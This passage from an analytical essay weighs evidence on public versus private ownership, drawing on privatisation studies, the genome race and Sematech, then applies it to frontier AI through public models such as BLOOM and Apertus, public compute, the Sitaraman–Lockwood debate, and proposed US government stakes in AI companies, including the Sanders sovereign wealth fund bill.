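Consumers don't necessarily share the gains. After Britain privatised its electricity generators in 1990, costs fell permanently by about 5 per cent a year compared with continued state ownership, but the companies and their shareholders captured more than the whole benefit, leaving consumers and the government worse off. Megginson and Netter conclude that privatisation "works", in that firms almost always become more efficient and profitable, but they admit there is little evidence about its effect on consumers.

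### Which firms states own

All these comparisons are subject to selection bias, because governments don't choose at random which firms to own or sell. They rescue failing companies and run services that private firms won't provide. When they privatise, they may sell the healthiest firms first to make the policy look good.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in performance between state-owned and private firms. Suppose an industry has 100 private firms, half earning 10 per cent on their assets and half earning 2 per cent. The government then rescues 20 of the weak firms by taking them over, and the change of ownership does not affect their returns. The state-owned firms will earn an average of 2 per cent and the remaining private firms 7 per cent.

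Roman Frydman and colleagues tried to address this problem in a survey of 506 medium-sized manufacturers in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. They tracked each firm over time and compared firms that governments sold early with firms sold later. Privatisation still helped, but only when outsiders bought the firm. It raised revenue but did not cut costs. Megginson and Netter think this study deals with selection best. But it took place just after the end of communism, when nearly everything else about these economies was changing too.

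In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other reforms can also look like effects of ownership. Canadian National, a state railway, had been much less productive than its private rival for years. It caught up between 1992 and 1995, while the government was preparing to sell it, and overtook the rival afterwards. In Poland, most manufacturers improved in the three years after 1990, before any large privatisation programme, once they faced foreign competition and believed that the government wouldn't rescue them. So a government can remove at least some of the soft budget constraint without selling anything.

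Selection would also affect comparisons of public and private AI. A government that bought only the AI companies investors had abandoned, as Schneier and Sanders propose, would own laboratories that looked worse than Google's from the start. Their later results would be weak evidence about public ownership without an estimate of how they would have done under private ownership.

### The argument over profit

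In *From State to Market Revisited*, Mühlenkamp (2013) argues that Megginson and Netter were biased towards privatisation. He says they chose their ten comparisons of state and private firms arbitrarily, and that many of the studies in their review rely on profit, which is a poor measure of a public service. If two water companies each spend £80 to supply a household, and one charges £100 and the other £80, the first makes a profit of £20 and the second makes nothing. Yet they are equally efficient, and the second is better for customers.

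Mühlenkamp collected earlier reviews, mostly of rich countries, and counted how many studies favoured each side. The balance depends heavily on which studies the reviewers included:

| Studies in the review | Number | Private firms better | No clear difference | Public firms better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many industries and measures | 153 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Costs and productivity only | 68 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
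| Rubbish collection and water | 35 | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| Markets with full competition | 16 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Markets without competition | 16 | 38% | 31% | 31% |

The reviews overlap, so the rows aren't independent evidence. Counting studies gives a small, weak study as much influence as a large, good one. A study that finds no clear difference may also just have had too little data. Mühlenkamp also reports a more careful analysis, which combined 46 estimates from 27 studies of rubbish collection and water. It found no systematic cost difference, and some signs that journals had been more willing to publish studies that found one.

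His criticism of profit as a measure is convincing for monopolies. It is weaker against Boardman and Vining, who also measured productivity and chose industries where most firms faced competition. Goldeng, Grünfeld and Benito, in *The Inferior Performance of State Owned Enterprises*, offer further evidence from Norway, where the state owns an unusually large part of the economy. They started with the accounts of all registered companies during the 1990s, then kept only markets where state and private companies competed. They left out oil, electricity and heavily regulated services. The state-owned companies still had lower returns and higher costs for each krone of sales. But this cost measure also depends partly on prices, because a company that charges less will have higher costs relative to its sales.

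Goldeng and colleagues also found that stronger competition hurt the results of state-owned companies less than those of private ones. They suggest that a government can see what good management looks like by watching rival companies, which makes it harder for its own managers to hide poor work. If that is right, a public AI laboratory would be easier for a government to supervise if it had private competitors than if it were a monopoly.

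### Innovation in state-owned firms

A firm can be wasteful and still invent things, so newer studies look at research directly. Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe (2019), in *Innovation at State-Owned Enterprises*, found that state-owned firms on European stock markets spend more on research than private ones because they can borrow from banks more easily. This advantage disappears when the firm is controlled by politicians worried about elections or run by political appointees. However, more research spending doesn't necessarily produce more inventions, and banks may lend to state-owned firms because they expect the state to rescue those firms.

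Castelnovo (2022), in *Innovation in private and state-owned enterprises*, counted patents in European Union countries from 2011 to 2018. State-owned firms did better on average than private ones in chemicals, motor vehicles, gas and electricity. The difference in high-tech manufacturing was not statistically significant.

The results from China are less favourable to state ownership. Former state-owned firms produce 26 per cent more patents than firms the state still owns, but fewer than firms it never owned, according to ITIF's *Former Chinese State-Owned Enterprises Produce More Patents* (2019), which summarises a study by Ann Harrison and colleagues. China may have sold its more inventive firms, and it still gives former state firms low-interest loans and subsidies, so the 26 per cent difference isn't purely an effect of ownership. *Innovation of Chinese POEs and SOEs*, using a World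 Bank survey, finds that private firms are more innovative only in provinces with more market-oriented economies.

Belloc (2014), in *Innovation in State-Owned Enterprises*, argues that state-owned firms do badly because of conditions that often, but not always, accompany state ownership, rather than because of ownership itself. The European finding about political appointees fits this argument well. The argument is encouraging for a public laboratory only if governments can avoid those conditions in practice, and it offers little reassurance if nearly all of them eventually appoint political allies.

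Patents are also a doubtful measure of innovation in frontier AI. A laboratory may keep its best training methods secret instead of patenting them, and a government that rewards patents will get more of them whether or not they are useful.

### The race for the human genome

In the 1990s a public project and a private company competed to read the whole sequence of human DNA. The public effort, the Human Genome Project, began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to put their data online within 24 hours for anyone to use.

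In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome in three years. The public Human Genome Project then brought its deadline forward to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft before the near-perfect sequence it had planned. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

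Many observers credit Celera with speeding up the public project. If they are right, the race supports having both a public laboratory and a private rival, because Celera created the urgency, while the public project finished the genome and made it free to use. The race also shows how competition can lower the standard of a first release. Scientists could take two years to correct the rough genome, but a developer that released a dangerous AI model might not get the chance to correct it.

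Celera's business also created a natural experiment, in which events sorted similar genes into different groups roughly as a researcher would have done. Until the public project had sequenced a gene, Celera could sell its data on that gene and require firms to negotiate a licence for any product based on it. The protection lasted two years at most. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, revised 2013) examines whether this protection discouraged later research.

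She traced 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

These gaps could be another case of selection, since the public project might have sequenced the most interesting genes first and left Celera with the less interesting ones. Williams therefore checked whether research on the same gene increased once Celera's protection ended, and compared Celera genes that became free early with those that became free late. Signs of how promising a gene had looked beforehand didn't predict when it became free, so the timing was close to random. She concluded that Celera's protection had reduced later research and product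 development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

This is much better evidence of cause and effect than most ownership studies provide, but Williams measured the effect of restricting access rather than ownership. Either a company or a government could have published the same data at once or kept it secret. In her comparison, private developers that release open-weight models would count as open and a classified public laboratory as closed.

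Restrictions don't always reduce follow-on research. Williams and Bhaven Sampat later compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had hardly any effect on it.

Williams also says that her result doesn't show that Celera's entry was bad for society. Celera held only 6 per cent of the genes, so if all genes were equally worth studying, a loss of 20 to 30 per cent on its share would reduce total follow-on research by less than 2 per cent. Getting the whole genome even a few months earlier could easily have been worth more than that. She suggests that a government could have kept both the race and the open access by paying Celera a lump sum to publish its data. A government could make the same offer to an AI developer for a safety technique without owning any part of the company.

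### Sematech and the cost of duplication

Governments can also pay competing companies to work together. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers founded Sematech, a research consortium, because they were falling behind Japanese competitors. The US government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared how much Sematech's members and other American chipmakers spent on research before and after it began. They estimated that membership led companies to cut their total research spending by about 9 per cent, or around $300 million a year combined.

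Suppose each member had been spending $100 million on research. If $9 million of that duplicated another member's work, the company could share the results, spend $91 million and learn just as much. But if the company cut the $9 million because its closest rivals were now partners, that money would have bought new knowledge. Spending falls by the same amount in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring what the research produced.

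Irwin and Klenow lean towards the explanation that Sematech saved its members from duplicating research. Most members kept paying for Sematech after federal funding ended in 1996, which supports this view, since they would hardly have done so if they had learned nothing from it. But if the view is right, the subsidy didn't produce extra research. The comparison between members and non-members also has a weakness, because the members were mostly large, established companies, while many of the non-members were small and growing fast.

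An AI consortium that cut spending by 9 per cent would be just as hard to judge. Sharing safety test results would probably be a real saving, but dropping a second team's independent safety tests might save the same amount and leave a fault undiscovered.

### Applying the results to frontier AI

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study of how ownership affects them, so the evidence has to come from other industries. Even if an effect has the same direction in AI, its size may differ. If an airline's productivity normally grew by 4 per cent a year, losing 2 percentage points would halve its progress. In an industry that doubled its productivity every year, losing 2 points would hardly matter, but halving its progress would leave it a year behind after two years. We can't tell from the airline study which of these losses to expect in AI.

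Telecoms may be a better guide than airlines or steel, because the technology was changing quickly. A study of 30 African and Latin American countries between 1984 and 1997 found that competition was the most useful reform. Privatisation helped only alongside an effective, independent regulator, and the study concluded that countries should not privatise a monopoly without one. In 23 richer countries, competition improved productivity, quality and prices, while privatisation had no clear effect. These findings count more against an exclusive AI project, public or private, than against a public laboratory with rivals.

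The gene results apply most directly to research that uses existing AI models. Requiring a licence to use knowledge can discourage other people's work for years, and AI researchers who can't examine a model's parameters face a similar obstacle. But a gene sequence costs almost nothing to use once it is public, whereas a large AI model needs expensive chips to run. Open access would therefore help AI researchers less, unless someone also supplied the compute.

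The studies of costs and productivity give some support to Khanna's prediction that public laboratories would be less capable, and the studies of research give less. None of these studies tests whether public ownership would make AI safer. In Hart and colleagues' model, private owners always have lower costs, so finding lower costs can't show whether the savings came from less waste or less care. A useful study would need to record accidents, near misses and skipped tests as well as costs. Karpoff could do something similar for Arctic exploration because expeditions reported their deaths and lost ships.

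## Public AI systems already built, and how good they are

Public bodies have built several large language models. These are a more direct test of Khanna's prediction than airlines or steelworks. None has matched the best private models of its time. But their developers also had much less money, stricter data rules and different aims, so public ownership is only one possible reason for the gap.

### BLOOM

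More than 1,000 volunteer researchers, coordinated by the private company Hugging Face, released the language model BLOOM in July 2022. The French state supplied computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, where training ran on 384 chips for three and a half months. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

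BLOOM was almost exactly the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was two years older. Researchers often estimate training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six, which gives about 3.9 × 10^23 operations for BLOOM and 3.2 × 10^23 for GPT-3. BLOOM still did slightly worse than GPT-3 in Stanford University's English-language tests of 30 models that year, perhaps because only about 30 per cent of its training data was English. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 a month after BLOOM's release, using roughly 50 times as much compute as BLOOM by outside estimates.

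The organisers had planned BLOOM as a year-long workshop, so nobody had the job of building a successor.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a richer public developer funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It trained the model on machines rented from Amazon, using about ten times BLOOM's compute. Falcon reached the top of Hugging Face's ranking of open models, but private companies' models soon passed it. The project was publicly funded but not democratically governed, because Abu Dhabi's residents don't elect their government.

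### Apertus

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. It has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. By the same rule of thumb, training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 16 times as many as BLOOM took, but less than a hundredth of the limit in MacAskill's treaty.

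Apertus is "fully open", which means that the team published its data, code and methods as well as its parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared it with other open models before any of them had learned to follow instructions. The second and third columns of scores below are averages of their results:

| Model | Developer | All six tests | Four English tests | Two multilingual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
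| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 67.5 | 72.5 | 57.6 |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss public institutions | 65.8 | 70.7 | 55.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | European partners with EU funding | 62.8 | 68.6 | 51.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute, a non-profit | 67.7 | 75.9 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 67.3 | 73.2 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 69.8 | 75.9 | 57.6 |

Apertus matched Meta's model and scored slightly below Alibaba's. But both of those models were about a year old at the time of the comparison, which included no closed models such as GPT-5, released a month earlier. The tests are also fairly poor at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. They mostly measure common sense and simple reasoning, and the small Apertus scored only 1.7 points below the large one, which is almost nine times its size.

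People who tried Apertus as a chatbot were less impressed, and within weeks some called it unusable and said it got basic questions wrong, according to Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, replies that the team built it as a base for others to adapt, not to compete with ChatGPT.

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It accepts images and sound, handles documents four times as long, and can reason step by step before it answers. In the developers' own tests, reported in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), this reasoning raised the small version's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The new model beat the first version on nearly every test, and its small version followed instructions better than all the models it was compared with. The paper also says that fully open models in general still trail open-weight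 ones.

Apertus 2.0 is already in training and should appear in 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. It will focus on programming, mathematics and carrying out long tasks alone, areas where private developers have also put much of their effort. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it will be the largest model that Switzerland can train on its own machines.

### What the public models add

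Anyone can check what went into Apertus, which hardly any private developer allows. Websites can publish a file that tells AI companies' crawlers to stay out. The Apertus team obeyed these files as they stood in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from data collected earlier. To stop the model from reciting its sources, the team skipped some tokens in each passage when scoring the model's predictions. The model therefore never learned those tokens and departs from the original text when it reaches them. This worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times.

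Small languages have also benefited. Romansh has about 60,000 speakers, too few to interest most companies. According to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), bilingual judges scored translations from German into one form of Romansh at 51.8 out of 100 for the first version and 77.1 for version 1.5. The organisation that promotes Romansh attributes the improvement to training material from its work with the University of Zurich. Private companies could use this material now that it is free, but they probably wouldn't have paid for it.

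Because Apertus is small and open, organisations can run it on their own computers. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses it to translate confidential government documents. A newsroom in Basel uses it to search cantonal parliament debates for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Swissinfo counts more than four million downloads but notes that downloads aren't the same as use. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 implementations outside the project.

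The team also published a charter of the 11 principles it trained Apertus to follow. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97 per cent of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. That is weaker evidence of democratic governance than it sounds, because respondents couldn't propose changes and few people would oppose principles such as giving clear answers or preventing harm. The process wasn't entirely Swiss either, since the team used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to judge how well draft answers fitted the charter.

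### Public computing power

A public developer needs somewhere to train its models. The best public machines in Europe are large by scientific standards but small beside private ones:

| Machine or site | Owner | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Lugano | Switzerland | About 10,700 | Running since 2024 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | EuroHPC and German partners | About 24,000 | Opened in September 2025 |
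| One AI gigafactory | Public and private partners | About 100,000 | Planned |
| Solstice, near Chicago | US Department of Energy, with Oracle and Nvidia | 100,000 | Announced in October 2025 |
| Colossus, Memphis | xAI | About 200,000 | Reached this size in 2025 |

Newer chips are faster, so these counts are only a rough guide to capacity. Electricity figures show a similar gap. JUPITER draws roughly 15 megawatts, while the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle rents for OpenAI has a planned capacity of about 1,200 megawatts. JUPITER's total budget, including six years of running costs, is around €500 million, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic owes for computing over twelve months.

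Public machines also have many users. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, had chosen 19 sites as AI Factories by late 2025. Each combines a supercomputer with technical help, and researchers and small companies can apply to use it free. A fast-track grant gives at most 50,000 chip-hours. At the training speed Xu and colleagues report, just adding images and sound to the small Apertus would take about 200,000 chip-hours. So the AI Factories are useful for adapting models or building small ones, but a frontier project would need a whole machine to itself for months.

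The planned gigafactories would come closer to the scale of private AI sites. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, with private partners paying much of the cost. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by that June, but the formal call for bids was delayed until 2026. Each gigafactory would have half as many chips as xAI had at one site in 2025.

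The American programme, the National AI Research Resource, started smaller. It gives academics access to computing, data and training. Its designers asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but it began in 2024 as a pilot that relied partly on computing time donated by AI companies. In 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to run it. Solstice is much more ambitious, but its private partners are helping to pay for it and will presumably want something in return.

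### Why the public models are behind

Money explains much of the gap between Apertus and the leading commercial models. Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same number of parameters and were trained on about the same amount of text, so they took about the same compute, and they scored about the same. Public ownership did no visible harm in that comparison, although the Swiss team had an extra year of published research to draw on. The leading companies were spending far more by then. xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, took around 5 × 10^26 operations to train by outside estimates, or about 80 times as many as Apertus.

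Compute doesn't fully explain the differences in model quality, however. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, with about half of Apertus 70B's compute, and roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on standard tests. V3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, while Apertus uses all of them. DeepSeek had also run many earlier experiments that aren't included in V3's compute figure. Even so, a Swiss team with the same chips and DeepSeek's know-how could apparently have built a much better model.

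The legal limits on data seem to have hurt performance less than one might expect. Dongyang Fan and other members of the Apertus team trained small models with and without the websites that had opted out. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but it weakened the models in specialised fields such as medicine, where a few publishers own much of the best text. This is the only cause isolated in a proper experiment. However, the models had just 1.5 billion parameters, and the harm will grow if more sites opt out.

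Test scores also reflect developers' aims. OLMo 2 used about a fifth as much compute as Apertus and scored more than three points higher on the English tests, but six points lower on the multilingual ones. Apertus's developers devoted about 40 per cent of their training data to languages other than English, and a company with mostly English-speaking customers would have had little reason to do the same.

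Talent is harder to assess, but the two technical reports hint at a problem with keeping people. Of the 17 members of the first core team, six were in the core team for version 1.5, two were among the other contributors, and nine were in neither group. This may be normal for a university project, since students finish their degrees and leave, but a company that lost half its core team within a year would be worried.

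Developers of open models, public or private, are also at a disadvantage because they get no data back when other people run the models on their own computers. OpenAI constantly learns where ChatGPT fails from its hundreds of millions of users. Blick reports that Proton, a Swiss software company, now offers Apertus in its chatbot and passes anonymised conversations to the Apertus researchers if users agree.

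No public model shows the effect of public management alone, because nobody has yet created a public laboratory with a frontier developer's budget and freedom to hire. Apertus is good evidence that a public team can build a competent model cheaply, but very weak evidence about what such a team could do with a hundred times the money.

### The Vanderbilt proposal and Lockwood's reply

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, proposed roughly that experiment for the United States. It also proposed that the government regulate private AI companies like public utilities. Lockwood, who worked with government supercomputers before moving into industry, annotated the paper almost line by line.

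Sitaraman and Pascal disagree with Lockwood most about staff. They think people who care about the mission would work for less, and that officials who could build AI would also be better at judging what companies try to sell them. Lockwood says affordable AI experts don't exist. He thinks the government would have to pay them more than the president's $400,000 a year, and that slow decisions would drive many away anyway. Apertus is weak evidence against him, since able researchers built it in universities. But it isn't a frontier model, and he is surely right that a laboratory trying to build one would have to compete for staff with companies that can offer shares.

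Sitaraman and Pascal distrust contractors because American defence contracts so often run late and over budget. They complain that existing programmes aren't truly public, since the research resource and the Pentagon's AI platform both depend on private suppliers. Lockwood replies that contractors run the Department of Energy's laboratories and have built excellent supercomputers for decades. He thinks such machines arrive late because nobody has built anything like them before, and that doing the work in-house wouldn't prevent the delays. Existing public systems support his view, since even Alps was built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise with Nvidia chips.

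Sitaraman and Pascal also worry that a company the government depends on might refuse to serve it. Their example is Elon Musk's control of Starlink satellites over Ukraine. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld something critical over politics, and doubted that a successful one would do so. Anthropic's later dispute with the Department of War shows that the risk is real, though the department found another supplier.

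One proposed rule would ban private companies from owning several layers of the industry at once. American law once stopped railways from owning the coal they carried, because a railway could overcharge rival mines. Lockwood thinks this is a bad comparison, since a data centre is useless without chips, whereas railways and coal each have many other uses. That difference seems to make the problem worse, because a cloud company that can't get chips has nothing else to sell. He is more convincing when he says that model developers already compete fiercely and have no clear path to profit.

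On safety, Sitaraman and Pascal would prefer officials in a classified facility, not company engineers, to be the first to encounter a dangerous new system. They say that companies tend to release products too early and that the government is good at guarding nuclear secrets. Lockwood answers that the leading laboratories are just as secure, and that the government looks good at guarding nuclear secrets only because nobody else is allowed to try. Neither side offers much evidence. Government secrecy has failed before, when the Soviet Union obtained bomb designs from the Manhattan Project.

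Lockwood also thinks that training a second set of frontier models for safety research would be a waste, and that the government should instead win the companies' trust and study their models. This would be much cheaper, but it would give companies a say in what the researchers may look at. A law granting inspectors access would avoid both that problem and the cost of training new models.

Sitaraman and Pascal say a public system would complement private ones. Lockwood says this is hard to tell apart from "compete against, poorly". Sitaraman and Pascal point to the Manhattan Project, the moon landings, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Lockwood replies that governments lead when there is no profit to be made, as with the moon landings, and that AI is profitable enough to attract companies anyway. Vaccines were profitable too, but the government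 mostly paid private companies to develop and make them, which is closer to what Lockwood recommends.

He also worries that a public laboratory would sit idle when Congress fails to pass a budget. If the laboratory had $10 billion of chips that lasted four years, each idle day would waste about $7 million, and a shutdown as long as the 43-day one in 2025 would waste about $300 million. Lockwood's own experience suggests that employing staff through a contractor could help. He worked for a contractor during a shutdown, and it kept paying him until the shutdown ended.

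He also doubted that a government laboratory could train a very large model to completion on one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, and said he would love to see one do it with a trillion parameters. A year later the Apertus team trained a model one-fourteenth of that size to completion on Alps, which was in the top ten.

Lockwood is more convincing on most questions about how to build a public system, while Sitaraman and Pascal are more convincing about dependence. But Sitaraman and Pascal's examples of public benefits, such as better services for veterans, don't require a public frontier model, because an agency could build those services on a model that someone else had trained.

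### Do free models make public ones unnecessary?

Several companies already give away models that are better than Apertus. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue that releasing models for free isn't enough, because most people can't use a model's parameters unless someone runs the model for them. They want public money for running, adapting and maintaining open models as well as for training them. Tan also co-wrote the Airbus for AI proposal.

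How much this matters depends on the model's size. The small Apertus needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer has. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs at least 671 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. That requires nine chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. At $2.50 an hour per chip, they would cost almost $200,000 a year.

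But hosting companies already rent out such models cheaply, because thousands of customers can share the same chips. Tan and colleagues answer that those companies can change their terms, and that a developer such as Meta can restrict its licence or stop releasing models. The hosting companies also have to rely on private developers for the most popular open models. In May 2025 people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about six million times a month, and the Allen Institute's fully open OLMo 2 7B only 29,000 times.

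Some critics of public AI say it is better to wait, because open models keep improving, or to regulate private AI instead. Tan and colleagues reply that the best open models still come from rich companies, and that rules can prevent harm but can't guarantee anyone access. They accept that public bodies can be slow and fall under the influence of special interests, but point to the internet, GPS and CERN as successes. Those examples are weaker evidence than they hope, because a list of famous projects leaves out the ones that failed.

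The critics currently have the better case on hosting. More than ten providers run Apertus, including the majority state-owned Swisscom and the private company Infomaniak, so Switzerland didn't have to create a new public service to make its model available. Tan and colleagues also concede that companies such as Meta would gain if taxpayers paid to run open models.

A government that wants AI in a neglected language could add its own data to a free model from a private company, which would be much cheaper than training one from scratch. SEA-LION, a project in Singapore, has adapted Apertus and other models to South-East Asian languages. A fair comparison would give the same Romansh material to Apertus and a Qwen model of the same size, and have the same judges mark both. If Qwen did better, it would be hard to justify training Apertus for Romansh alone.

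The case for training public models would then depend on knowing what is in them and being able to make another. Schlag gives the second reason himself when he says that nobody can count on access to foreign AI. Downloaded models would keep working through another cut-off like the Fable 5 shutdown, but they become outdated quickly, and a country that has never trained a model can't replace them. The Swiss project has received a grant of about 20 million francs, in addition to computing time. That is a small price for keeping a team that knows how to train models, even if most people continue to use better ones.

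## Government shareholdings in AI companies: deals, bills and objections

A government can own part of an AI company instead of training its own models. The US government has bought shares in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly offered the government some of its own shares. A Senate bill would take half the stock of every large AI company as a tax.

### Intel and what came after

In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take about a tenth of the company. The government bought 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion, at about $20.50 each, using money already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. Intel described the stake in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance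 or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

The Intel investment has done very well, though not quite as well as Trump claims. In September he told TIME magazine that it had made about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By Mint's figures, the whole stake was worth $61 billion at its peak, so the paper profit never exceeded about $52 billion. By late October the paper profit was about $32 billion. Taxpayers still gained a lot, since Intel would otherwise have received most of the money as grants. But one successful holding is weak evidence that officials invest well. An analyst quoted by Mint complains that Washington has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer.

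Government influence over a company doesn't always depend on owning shares. Trump pressured Intel's chief executive before the government owned any of the company. In November the White House helped get Nvidia's chief executive reinstated, CBS News reported, although the government owned no Nvidia stock. In U.S. Steel, the government holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some company decisions.

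Trump is considering a stake in Nvidia too, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Nvidia has no grant like Intel's for the government to convert into shares, so it is unclear how a deal would work. The government would also own part of a company whose sales to China it restricts.

### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced his own plan in June 2026. Trump liked the idea, but his cabinet disagreed about what to do with the shares. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) cites a report that the commerce secretary wanted a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The treasury secretary wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children.

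In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of the company. Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories but said of buying stakes in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." By early December the government had announced no stake in either company.

A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth little per citizen, even though the total would be large for a government. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each American. A fund that held the stake and paid out 5 per cent of its value each year would give each person about $7 a year.

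Sanders told the Associated Press that offers like this are meant to "buy off the public". Altman met him in June and agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies, but not half.

### The Sanders bill: who pays and who votes

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It starts from the common-inheritance argument, calling AI a "public resource" that gets its value from humanity's books, code, conversations and ideas.

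The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nvidia and many makers of factory robots would therefore have to pay, as well as frontier developers. A company could sell the Swiss model Apertus without paying the tax, because Apertus was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

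Each company would have to issue new shares to the government until the government held half of every class of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. A company that paid too little would owe enough extra stock to raise the government's share to roughly 60 per cent.

The bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Google could then no longer fund its AI research directly from advertising profits. The bill would also bar any firm with a non-AI business from holding the separated AI company. Read literally, this ban would make Amazon give up its shares in Anthropic.

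Seven commissioners would run the fund for five-year terms. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by the leaders of both houses of Congress. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in an AI company. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weaker than it looks, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several agencies who had similar protection while they challenged their dismissals in court.

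The commissioners would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals, so the commissioners would have to decide whether, for example, a safer model that destroyed more jobs was an improvement. The representatives could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

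Companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills was unlawful. Trump's deals differ because the companies have formally consented, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out, though some may have felt they had no choice. Sanders's tax would have Congress's approval, which Truman lacked, but owners could still argue that the government was taking their property without paying for it.

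The bill had no cosponsors in June, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will control Congress from then, but Trump can still veto a new version.

### What the public could block and what it could not command

Sanders told reporters that the fund would let Americans prevent AI developments that harm them, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Exactly half the votes would give the fund a lot of power to stop things but less power to start them:

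| Decision | Who usually makes it | Could the fund block it? | Could the fund order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the company or changing its charter | Board and shareholders | Yes | Not alone |
| Replacing the chief executive | Board | Yes, with half the seats | Only with a majority of seats |
| Releasing a model | Managers | Only if the board takes over the decision | Only with a majority of seats |
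| Pausing training at every company | Each company separately | Not applicable | Probably not |

In practice the fund might get a majority of the votes cast, because many shareholders don't vote. If the private half of a company cast only 80 per cent of its votes, the fund would have 50 of every 90, which could be enough to elect most of the board. Winning control of the board would be harder at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors through one special share. If that share counts as stock, Anthropic would have to give the fund a second one. The bill doesn't specify how two holders with equal rights would choose the same directors.

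The last row of the table matters most for safety. In the race model, a common owner could let every laboratory slow down together. Yet the bill bars the commission from voting its shares to coordinate the "competitive conduct" of rival companies, and a joint pause might well break that rule. American Action Forum complains instead that nobody could enforce the rule, because the fund's representatives at every company would have the same goals. Both problems could arise, since representatives could quietly vote alike on minor matters while a company sued to stop an open agreement to pause. An explicit exception for safety would let the commission vote for a joint pause.

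### Where the $1,000 would come from

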